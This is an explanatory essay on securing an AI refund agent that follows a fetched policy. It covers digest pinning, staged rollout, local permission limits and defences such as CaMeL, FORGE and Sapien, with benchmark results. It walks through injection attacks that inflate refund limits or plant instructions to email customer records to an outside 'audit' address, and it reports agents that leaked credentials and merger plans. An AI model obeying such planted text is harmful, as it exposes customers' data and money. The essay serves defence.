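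A reviewer also has to notice when a link changes. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) tested copies of real skills in which only an address had been changed. Ten of the 15 copies changed no more than two lines, and none added any instructions. One agent sent a pair of credentials to the attacker, another sent a complete document, and others downloaded software installers. A pinned digest would block each of these copies at first, but a reviewer who missed the changed address could approve the new digest.

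The digest doesn't always cover all of a skill's files. Cloudflare's index can list a skill as either a single instruction file or an archive of all its files. The upgrade plan for Cloudflare's format proposed listing two skills as single files, even though one also had reference documents and the other had scripts. The agent would find these extra files through links in the main one. This would make installation simple, but the digest in the index wouldn't cover the extra files.

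The shop could deal with most of this by requiring a separate pinned digest for every page from which its agent takes instructions, including pages that other pinned pages link to. Jia and colleagues found that 60% to 78% of the security-relevant skills that other skills depended on could be reached only through a further dependency, so a reviewer who read only the first skill would have missed them. A refund policy should need few links, and the shop could copy the relevant rules into the main document. Some information, such as an order's delivery status, has to stay live, but the agent should treat it as a fact about the order and not take rules from it.

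### Updating a pinned policy

With a pinned digest, the shop has to approve each new policy before its agents can use it. Suppose the shop belongs to a chain that runs 10,000 agents. An update could go as follows:

1. A program with no power to pay refunds fetches the new policy, computes its digest and records when it first saw it.
2. The program compares the raw text with the approved version. Attack A appears as one changed number, and attack B as a new paragraph. The program lists any changed links separately.
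3. Somebody who knows the refund rules, and didn't write the change, reads the comparison.
4. A test agent with imitation payment and email tools handles a set of old requests, including the $900 dishwasher, and staff compare its decisions with the right answers.
5. The chain releases the new digest to 100 agents.
6. If payments and outgoing email look normal, it widens the release to 1,000 agents and then to all of them.
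7. If something goes wrong, it restores the previous policy from a saved copy, without relying on the policy service.

The last step can conflict with the protection against replayed policies. An agent that refuses any signed version older than the latest it has accepted will also refuse a genuine return to the old policy. The chain can avoid this by signing the old text again under a new version number.

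Releasing the policy to a few agents catches common problems better than rare ones. If a bad policy affects a share *r* of requests and the first agents handle *n* requests, the chance that at least one of those requests shows the problem is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose the 100 agents handle 500 requests. If 2% of customers ask for more than $200, attack A will almost certainly affect at least one request. But an attacker could write a policy that raises the limit only for customers who mention a certain phrase. If that policy affected one request in 10,000, the chance of the attack showing up in the trial would be about 5%. The reviewer in step 3 has a much better chance of catching it, because the phrase has to be in the policy's text.

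Most skill registries have nothing like this process. *skills registry threat models* notes that agents can usually get a new version as soon as its author publishes it, so the first person to install a malicious version is in effect the first to test it. Some package managers now wait 24 to 72 hours before offering users a new version, but this is not yet common for skills.

### What a 24-hour wait gains and costs

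A wait is simpler than a full review, and a calculation shows what it can do. Suppose the chain's 10,000 agents each check the policy service once an hour, at evenly spread times, and accept whatever they receive. If an attacker alters the policy for 15 minutes, the number of agents that fetch it is

10,000 × 15/60 = 2,500.

Having one central program fetch the policy for everyone doesn't improve this average. The program would have a 25% chance of checking during the attack, and if it did, all 10,000 agents would get the altered policy. The advantage of a central program is that a review or a wait only has to be added in one place.

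Now suppose every agent waits to use a new version until 24 hours after its own software first detects it. The wait has to start then, rather than at the publication date in the file, because an attacker could write an earlier date. If the shop discovers the altered policy and withdraws it within those 24 hours, no agent will use it.

The agents must keep checking while they wait. An agent that downloaded the altered policy and installed it a day later without checking again would run it long after the shop had repaired the service. The software should therefore accept a new version only if every hourly check during the wait has returned the same digest, and should restart the wait if the digest changes.

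The wait also helps only if somebody uses it to check the new version. In the skills.sh campaign, it would have protected people from the two malicious Python packages, which defenders caught within about two hours, but not from the harmful skills, which stayed up for three weeks. The shop is in a better position than those users because it knows whether it has changed its own policy. If the head of customer service gets a message when a new digest first appears, that person can recognise a forgery without technical analysis.

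But the wait also delays an urgent correction by a day. Without it, all 10,000 agents would have the correction within an hour. The attack and the delay are easier to compare in agent-hours, meaning one agent working for one hour under the wrong policy. In the 15-minute attack, 2,500 agents keep the altered policy until their next check an hour later, for a total of 2,500 agent-hours. Delaying a correction by a day adds 10,000 × 24 = 240,000 agent-hours, or 96 times as many.

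More generally, a bad version that stays up for *L* hours causes 10,000 × *L* agent-hours. Let *a* be the number of such attacks per year, *u* the number of urgent corrections, and *c_bad* and *c_stale* the average loss per agent-hour under an altered and an outdated policy. If the shop catches every attack within the 24 hours, the wait reduces its total loss when

a · L · c_bad > u · 24 · c_stale.

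With one six-hour attack every ten years and two urgent corrections a year, an hour under an altered policy would have to do more than 80 times as much harm as an hour under an outdated one. That seems likely for attack B, since the shop can't get leaked customer records back. It is less obvious for attack A, where the shop loses money on some refunds. These inputs are invented, and nobody has good figures for how often attackers alter policy services, so the formula is more useful for seeing which factors matter than for producing an answer. If the agents use whatever cache lifetime the server sets, a 15-minute attack can leave 2,500 of them with the altered policy for a whole day, so the agents should set their own maximum.

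The chain could let an urgent correction skip the wait if two managers approve it, which would remove most of the cost on the right-hand side. The approval should come by a separate route, because an attacker could mark a forged policy "urgent". The chain could also keep a local switch that sends every refund request to a human. Staff could use it within minutes, whether the problem was an attack or a mistake, without writing a new policy first.

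### When an old policy is the greater danger

Reviewing new text protects the shop only if the old text is safe to keep using. Suppose a dishwasher turns out to be a fire hazard, and the old policy has the agent advise customers to keep using it until an engineer visits. A day's delay for review could injure someone, while an unreviewed refund rule would probably do no worse than lose the shop money. The old policy is also the greater danger if customers have found a costly loophole in it, if a change in the law has made it illegal, or if the version the shop pinned was already malicious.

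That last case is difficult because a pin preserves bad text as reliably as good text. *skills registry threat models* points out that a registry that "yanks" a skill often only removes it from a list, which doesn't help anyone who already has a copy. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill still in another project's repository. A system that pins digests therefore also needs a way to ban them. A ban can reasonably skip the wait, because an attacker who issued a false one could at worst take away a good policy, which would be annoying but wouldn't cause a $5,000 payment.

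An unreviewed policy is usually more dangerous than an outdated one when the agent can move money or private data and the rules rarely change. If the shop's ordinary refund policy stays at $200 for an extra day, some customers wait for a supervisor, but an extra hour of attack B could expose every customer record the agent can read.

### Failing open or closed

The agents also need a rule for when they can't fetch or verify a policy. They can carry on (fail open) or stop (fail closed). Claude Code carries on by default, but administrators can make it stop instead. A refund agent can apply a separate rule to each kind of failure and each kind of action.

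If the service returns text that doesn't match the pinned digest, the agent should never use that text. It can keep working from its last approved copy and raise an alert. The mismatch may be a mistake, since publishers sometimes update a file and forget to update its digest, and an agent with no saved copy would have to stop because of it. When OpenAI's plugin portal imports skills from a server and the server returns an invalid list, the portal likewise keeps the previous copy. A developer who wants to remove every skill has to return an explicitly empty list.

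If the service doesn't reply at all, the last approved copy is again the natural choice, until it becomes too old to trust. The shop can set that age in advance. The difficult case is an agent with no usable copy. If it fails open and decides refunds by its own judgement, an attacker can remove the $200 limit just by blocking the service. If it fails closed, the same attacker can stop all refunds. The shop has to choose which of these it would rather suffer, and the answer depends on the action:

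| Action | No approved copy, or the copy is too old | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer where an order is | Carry on | The refund policy doesn't affect the answer |
| Pay a refund of any size | Pass the request to a supervisor | The shop can pay late, but may not recover a wrong payment |
| Warn a customer about a dangerous product | Carry on, using a warning stored locally | Silence could cause an injury |

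Passing requests to a supervisor works only while there are enough supervisors. If 10,000 agents lost their policy at once, requests could arrive faster than staff could handle them, and someone would be tempted to switch the check off. The shop can reduce that risk by storing an approved copy of the policy with every agent from the start and renewing it well before it expires.

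## Reading policy text with the least authority

Signing and pinning both depend on somebody noticing a bad policy before approving it. If a reviewer misses attack B's extra paragraph, the shop's agent will receive an approved policy, with a valid signature and the right digest, that includes an order to email out customer records. The shop can limit the harm by deciding beforehand what a refund policy may affect.

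*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its principles for designing secure systems. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Applied to reading, it means that text an agent fetched to decide a refund may influence only that decision.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, define the principle formally for agents. Let *T_q* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils a request *q*. An agent exceeds its privilege if it takes any action *τ* for which

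τ ∉ T_q.

For a refund request, *T_q* might include looking up the order, fetching the policy, paying the refund or referring the request, and sending a receipt. It would not include emailing other people's records. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that nobody generally knows *T_q* in advance, but a refund agent repeats the same few tasks, so the shop's developers can write down something close to it.

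### The intersection rule

What they write down is the local limit, the most the agent may do under rules that the policy service can't change. The remote policy can then narrow the agent's permissions but never widen them:

effective permission = local limit ∩ remote policy.

Cloud administrators already work this way. According to AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a user's effective permissions are the intersection of the user's own policy and a boundary set by an administrator, and an explicit denial in either overrides any permission. The table applies the rule to the shop, which locally limits each refund to $500 and allows email only to the customer who made the request.

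| Policy the agent receives | What the remote policy permits | What the local limit permits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Refunds up to $200 | Refunds up to $500 | Refunds up to $200 |
| Attack A | Refunds up to $5,000 | Refunds up to $500 | Refunds up to $500 |
| Attack B | Email to the "audit" address | Email to the requesting customer | No email to the "audit" address |

Attack B fails, but Attack A partly succeeds because refunds between $200 and $500 no longer need approval. A customer could also ask for $450 twice, so the local limit should cap the total refunded on each order as well as each refund.

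The $300 between the two limits is the most an attacker can add to a refund, and also the most by which the head of customer service can raise the limit without changing the agents. A local limit of $200 would stop attack A but would also prevent the service from raising refunds. A limit of $5,000 would cover a product recall but give almost no protection. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's needs change as it works, so a fixed grant of authority is either too small to finish the job or larger than most of the job requires. The shop probably does best with a low limit for ordinary days and a separate, local procedure for raising it during a recall.

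Permissions involve more than amounts of money. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes an agent's scope with four sets: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the pairs of actions it may not combine (*X*). Two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The first three sets can only shrink, and the list of forbidden combinations can only grow. A remote policy could therefore ban the agent from reading customer records and sending email in the same session, but it couldn't lift such a ban that the shop had set locally.

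*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same idea when one agent hands work to another. In its example, a coordinating agent may send contract summaries only to the user and to internal systems. If the coordinating agent tries to give a formatting agent permission to post to an outside address, the software rejects the grant before that agent's model proposes anything. Attack B has the same structure, with the policy service in place of the coordinating agent.

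### What the intersection can't prevent

An attacker can set the remote refund limit to zero. The intersection of the remote and local limits is then zero too, because a local limit can't authorise a payment that the remote policy doesn't allow. Every customer who wants a refund has to wait for a supervisor until somebody repairs the policy.

An attacker can also do damage by deleting a restriction. Suppose the policy excludes gift cards from refunds and the local limit doesn't cover them. If an attacker removes that exclusion, the agent will refund gift cards up to $500. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* likewise warns administrators that removing a boundary may increase what a user can do. The shop should put any essential restriction in the local limit. For the same reason, the software should treat an empty policy file as permitting nothing.

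Duties are harder, because intersection deals only with what an agent may do. A policy might require the agent to alert a supervisor whenever a customer reports smoke from an appliance. If an attacker deletes this rule, the agent breaks no limit by staying silent. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that a check on individual tool calls can't naturally express a requirement that something must eventually happen. Their system checks the agent's whole plan before any tool runs. It translates the plan into a map of possible steps and uses a program called a model checker to test every path against formal rules. The shop's rule would be

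Always(smoke_reported ⇒ Eventually(supervisor_alerted)).

If some path ends without an alert, the model checker returns that path as a counterexample, and the model can try to repair its plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also works only if the rule is still there, so the shop has to store its most important duties locally. The policy service could add others, but the software should refuse any duty that requires an action outside the local limit. Otherwise an attacker could repeat attack B by adding the duty "always copy the auditors".

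### CaMeL: a planner that never reads the policy

Software can compute an intersection only if it can interpret both sides. The $500 limit is a number in a configuration file, but the refund policy is prose, so the system has to extract the $200 from it without treating the rest of the text as instructions.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, does this with two language models. As Nikolaou and colleagues describe it, the process has five steps:

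1. A planner model reads the trusted request, but no fetched text, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It never shows the results to the planner.
3. When the program needs a fact from a document, a second model reads the document and returns the fact in a fixed form, such as a number. This reader has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a label recording where it came from and who may see it.
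5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

For the dishwasher, the program could be:

```
policy = get_refund_policy()
limit = read_number("refund limit in dollars", policy)
if amount <= min(limit, 500):
    pay_refund(order, amount)
else:
    ask_supervisor(order)
```

Attack B might fool the reader, but the reader can return only a number, and the program has no step that sends email to auditors. In attack A, the reader correctly reports $5,000 and the program reduces it to $500. The protection is weaker if the reader is allowed to return free text, because the attacker's paragraph can then pass through as the answer. The paragraph would still be only labelled data, but it could do harm if a later step gave it to a model with tools.

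CaMeL assumes that the user and some of the tools are trustworthy. The shop should not treat the policy service as one of those trusted tools. The shop's users shouldn't be able to dictate the program either, because they are customers with an interest in larger refunds. The shop's developers could write the program once themselves, so that the customer supplies only an order number and a complaint.

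A fixed program would also avoid a practical problem with the planner, which has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, and so needs an exact description of what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add the missing descriptions to two benchmarks before CaMeL could complete a reasonable number of tasks.

#### How CaMeL performed

In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL with 15 downloadable models, 13 of them small (1.7 to 12 billion parameters). They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated office work, Slack messages, banking and travel while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents read.

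| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 2,322 of 13,935 | 20 of 13,935 |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Tokens per run | 28,000 | 93,700 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but more than halved the number of ordinary tasks completed, partly because small models often fail to write working programs. One of them never produced a runnable program in 68% of its runs. Gemma-4-12B almost always produced one, and under attack it completed 55.5% of tasks with CaMeL, compared with 63.4% without. A shop using a leading model, or a program written by its own developers, should therefore see a smaller drop than the average.

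*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested CaMeL on newly generated attacks. With CaMeL, 2.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 17.5% without a defence, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected text, let 7.5% of the attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests only about 40 cases. The difference between 2.5% and 7.5% may therefore be two attacks. PromptArmor would be a poor fit for a policy service because it would have to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the shop's.

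Xu and colleagues also built an alternative, CapLite, that doesn't require the model to write a program. The model lists the consequential actions it will take before it reads any fetched data. Ordinary code then allows each action only if every important detail, such as a recipient or an amount, appears in the user's request. No attack succeeded in 13,935 runs, and CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, using 17,100 tokens per run. When Xu and colleagues let the model add actions after reading the data, 53 of 7,432 attacks (0.7%) succeeded. An agent that relies on a fetched policy to decide what to do next faces the same danger.

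### FORGE: labels that follow the text

A provenance label records where a piece of text came from, and is kept by software outside the model. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that combines these labels with formal rules to trace what may have influenced each action. A rule that denies an action overrides one that allows it. If FORGE blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

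FORGE assumes that a model's message depends on everything in its context. This is awkward for a policy service, because once the agent has read the refund policy, FORGE treats every later action as depending on it. If the shop labels the policy as untrusted and forbids payments influenced by untrusted text, the agent can never pay a refund.

A better rule considers each part of the action separately. The policy text may influence the amount of a refund, but not who receives an email. The shop could write the second half as

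Deny(a) :- SendsEmail(a), not ToRequestingCustomer(a).

Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The strict version blocked any consequential action once the agent had read untrusted text. The finer-grained version checked the origin of each action and its arguments. In every condition below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

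| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Mean time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.93 s |
| List of permitted tools | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | – |
| FORGE, strict rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.18 s |
| FORGE, finer rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.70 s |

Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the finer rules as under the strict ones, with almost the same security. The finer rules still lowered ordinary task success by about 21 percentage points compared with no added defence.

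Another of their tests closely resembled attack B. A document contained instructions for an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini to send top-secret merger plans to an outside address as part of a mandatory compliance audit. Although its prompt included a warning against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in every trial across three configurations, with five trials each, and the agent still completed its legitimate task every time.

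Enforced rules can also improve ordinary customer service. τ²-Bench simulates airline and retail customers and gives the agent long written policies on matters such as cancellations and refunds. Palumbo and colleagues translated these policies into formal rules and kept the prose in the agent's context. Average task success across Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini did slightly worse. The average cost of an airline conversation rose by less than a cent, to 26.6 cents.

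That test had no attackers, and its rules were fixed in advance. A shop that had a language model translate each new version of its policy into rules would also need to check the translation. Palumbo and colleagues recommend confirming that every requirement in the prose has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the prose. These checks would catch a careless translation, but not a faithful translation of an attacker's policy.

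### Sapien: rules written before the agent reads anything

Handwritten rules suit an agent with one job, but no single set fits a general assistant that might pay a bill and then plan a holiday. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write new rules for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Because the model is given no emails, web pages or other fetched text at this stage, an attacker who controls only such text can't influence the rules.

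The rules specify which tool calls the agent may make and in what order, and can refer to earlier results. For the request "pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices, and may then pay only Acme and only the amount listed. Ordinary code checks each call. Some rules also use a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, but the answer can only restrict the agent further.

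Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had taken complete control of the agent, then checked whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. This is a harsher test than counting how often injections succeed against a model, so the results aren't comparable with those for CaMeL and FORGE. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and tested on AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools.

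| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a list of permitted tools | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Tasks completed with Sapien | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 than with no rules | 66–144 s, against 12–62 s |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% | Within 4% of the rate with no rules | 679 s, against 548 s |
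| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% | 43 of 80 runs, against 45 | – |

Most of the attacks that Sapien failed to block worked through the content of something the agent was allowed to write, such as a file or a message. When Sapien blocked legitimate work, the rules were often based on a wrong guess about the data. In one case, they required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

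A policy service creates a special difficulty for Sapien. Some requests, such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", can't be turned into rules in advance. In that case, Sapien leaves a gap in the rules, lets the agent fetch the list, and has the model write the missing rules from its contents. Tiffany and colleagues argue that this respects the user's wishes, because the user has delegated the details to the list, but they acknowledge that anyone who can edit the list can add malicious tasks.

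"Fetch the refund policy and follow it" is the same kind of request. If an attacker has added attack B, the model may write a rule that permits the email to the auditors. Sapien gives the model the original rules as context when it fills the gap, but those rules don't limit what the model can add. The shop would have to enforce that limit itself, by allowing only actions that both the new rules and its own rules permit. It would also want to generate the new rules only once for each version of the policy, since filling a gap took 74 to 196 seconds.

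### A registry that ignores what the text claims about itself

Attackers often word their text as official policy. In the design that Santos-Grueiro proposes alongside the study of lost policies, such wording has no effect. Trusted policies are in a registry outside the conversation, and a document that calls itself "system policy" remains an untrusted document. Each registry entry has an identifier and a set of fields. The shop's refund rule might look like this:

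- Issuer: head of customer service
- Scope: retail refunds
- Subject: the retail refund agent
- Action: pay a refund
- Object: the order in the current request
- Effect: allow
- Condition: the amount is at most $200
- Priority: ordinary
- Evidence: the order record

Before each call to the model, the software selects every policy that could apply to any action the agent might take. If the policies don't all fit in the space reserved for them, the software stops. Otherwise, it adds the conversation and other data in the remaining space and records which policies the model received. When the model proposes an action, a separate program checks the action against the registry entry and ignores the model's explanation. Tying the rule to an order number instead of "this order" also prevents it from being applied to the wrong order.

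The design has little experimental support so far. In the 48 overload tests, it had no measured advantage over exact reinsertion with a size check, and it stopped slightly more often (27 or 31 times, depending on the version, against 25). The registry protects against a compromised service only if something outside the service fills in the issuer. If the policy service could write "head of customer service" in that field, so could an attacker who controlled it. The shop should therefore take the issuer from a verified signature.

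### Open-ended guidance and scoped delegation

The main objection to this approach is that useful guidance doesn't fit into fields. Neither "Refund the customer if the damage was not their fault" nor advice on how to treat a customer whose kitchen has flooded can be written as a number. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 papers on defences, found that most of the defences can't support tasks in which the agent's next steps depend on what it reads, such as following the commands in a project's readme file. Qu and colleagues agree that planning without seeing outside content severely restricts an agent, and that relaxing this separation brings back the original risk.

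Their principle of scoped delegation, under which a recipe can govern the cooking but not a bank transfer, offers a possible solution. It restricts which actions the text can authorise without limiting the text's length or subtlety.

The shop can use a reader without tools in the same way. It gives the reader the whole refund policy, the customer's complaint and the relevant order. The reader returns a decision to pay, refuse or refer to a supervisor, along with an amount if the decision is to pay. It can weigh fault, hardship and written advice about flooded kitchens, because only its answer has to fit into fields. Other software then applies the $500 limit and pays the refund. The reader never sees other customers' records, so a misleading policy could not make it leak them.

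*Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of delegation that the shop could combine. The shop could let the policy govern refunds only up to $500 (scoped delegation) and only for orders from the past year (conditional delegation), and require two managers to agree to refunds above $500 (group delegation).

The tools should be equally narrow. Tiffany and colleagues note that software can easily check a tool that takes a recipient and an amount, but not one that runs any program it receives. Instead of a general email tool, the shop's agent could have one that takes an order number, looks up the customer's address itself and sends a standard receipt. The agent would then have no tool that could carry out Attack B.

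Scoped delegation does not protect the decision itself. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully protecting the choice of actions and the flow of data, but not protecting at all against text that distorts the model's judgement. An attacker could rewrite the guidance so that the agent, while staying within scope, refuses every customer who mentions a lawyer or pays every claim just under $500. The shop could detect this only by looking at many decisions together or by comparing the policy with a copy it trusts.

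Messages to customers are another weak point because CapLite doesn't restrict their text. The attacks that still had an effect against FORGE on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final reply. An altered policy could make the agent tell customers to confirm their card details on a fraudulent website. Standard wording for refund decisions would prevent this, but the agent would sound stiffer to the owner of the flooded kitchen.

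### Where people still have to approve

When the local limit blocks an action that might be right, the shop needs a person's approval. Examples are a $900 refund, a request to raise the $500 limit for a recall, and any new destination for customer data. Tiffany and colleagues point out that whether a permitted action deserves confirmation depends on how easily the user could reverse it and how much risk the user accepts, and software cannot infer either from the request.

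Asking about everything else would waste the supervisors' attention. Sapien therefore returns a blocked action to the agent instead of asking the user. In the full Toolathlon test, the agent found a permitted alternative within one retry 84% of the time. On AgentDojo, it recovered from only 17 of 54 blocks, mostly because the user had asked for the blocked action itself. A refund above the limit is likewise what the user asked for, so it should go straight to a supervisor.

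Approval fails if the supervisor relies on the agent's account of the policy. After attack A, the agent might report that a $900 refund is well within the $5,000 limit, and the supervisor would have no reason to object. Santos-Grueiro similarly argues that when an agent works from an incomplete set of rules, the people who review its decisions lack the same rules. The approval screen should show the amount, the order and the shop's own copy of the policy, all retrieved without the agent.

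An agent can also apply an approval more widely than the supervisor intended. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a drug-safety system whose agents needed approval before they queried a database of drug labels. Each approval covered only the session that obtained it. FORGE reduced unauthorised queries from 40 in 15 trials to none, and the agents still answered every question correctly. The shop should likewise tie each approval to one order and one amount, so that the agent can't reuse it for the next customer.

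Attackers can also exploit the supervisors' workload. If they set the refund limit to zero, every request needs approval, which makes consent fatigue more likely. If they set it to $499 instead, no request below that amount reaches a supervisor. To detect both attacks, the shop could set alarms on the daily number of referrals and the daily total paid, and have staff check a random sample of completed refunds against their own copy of the policy.
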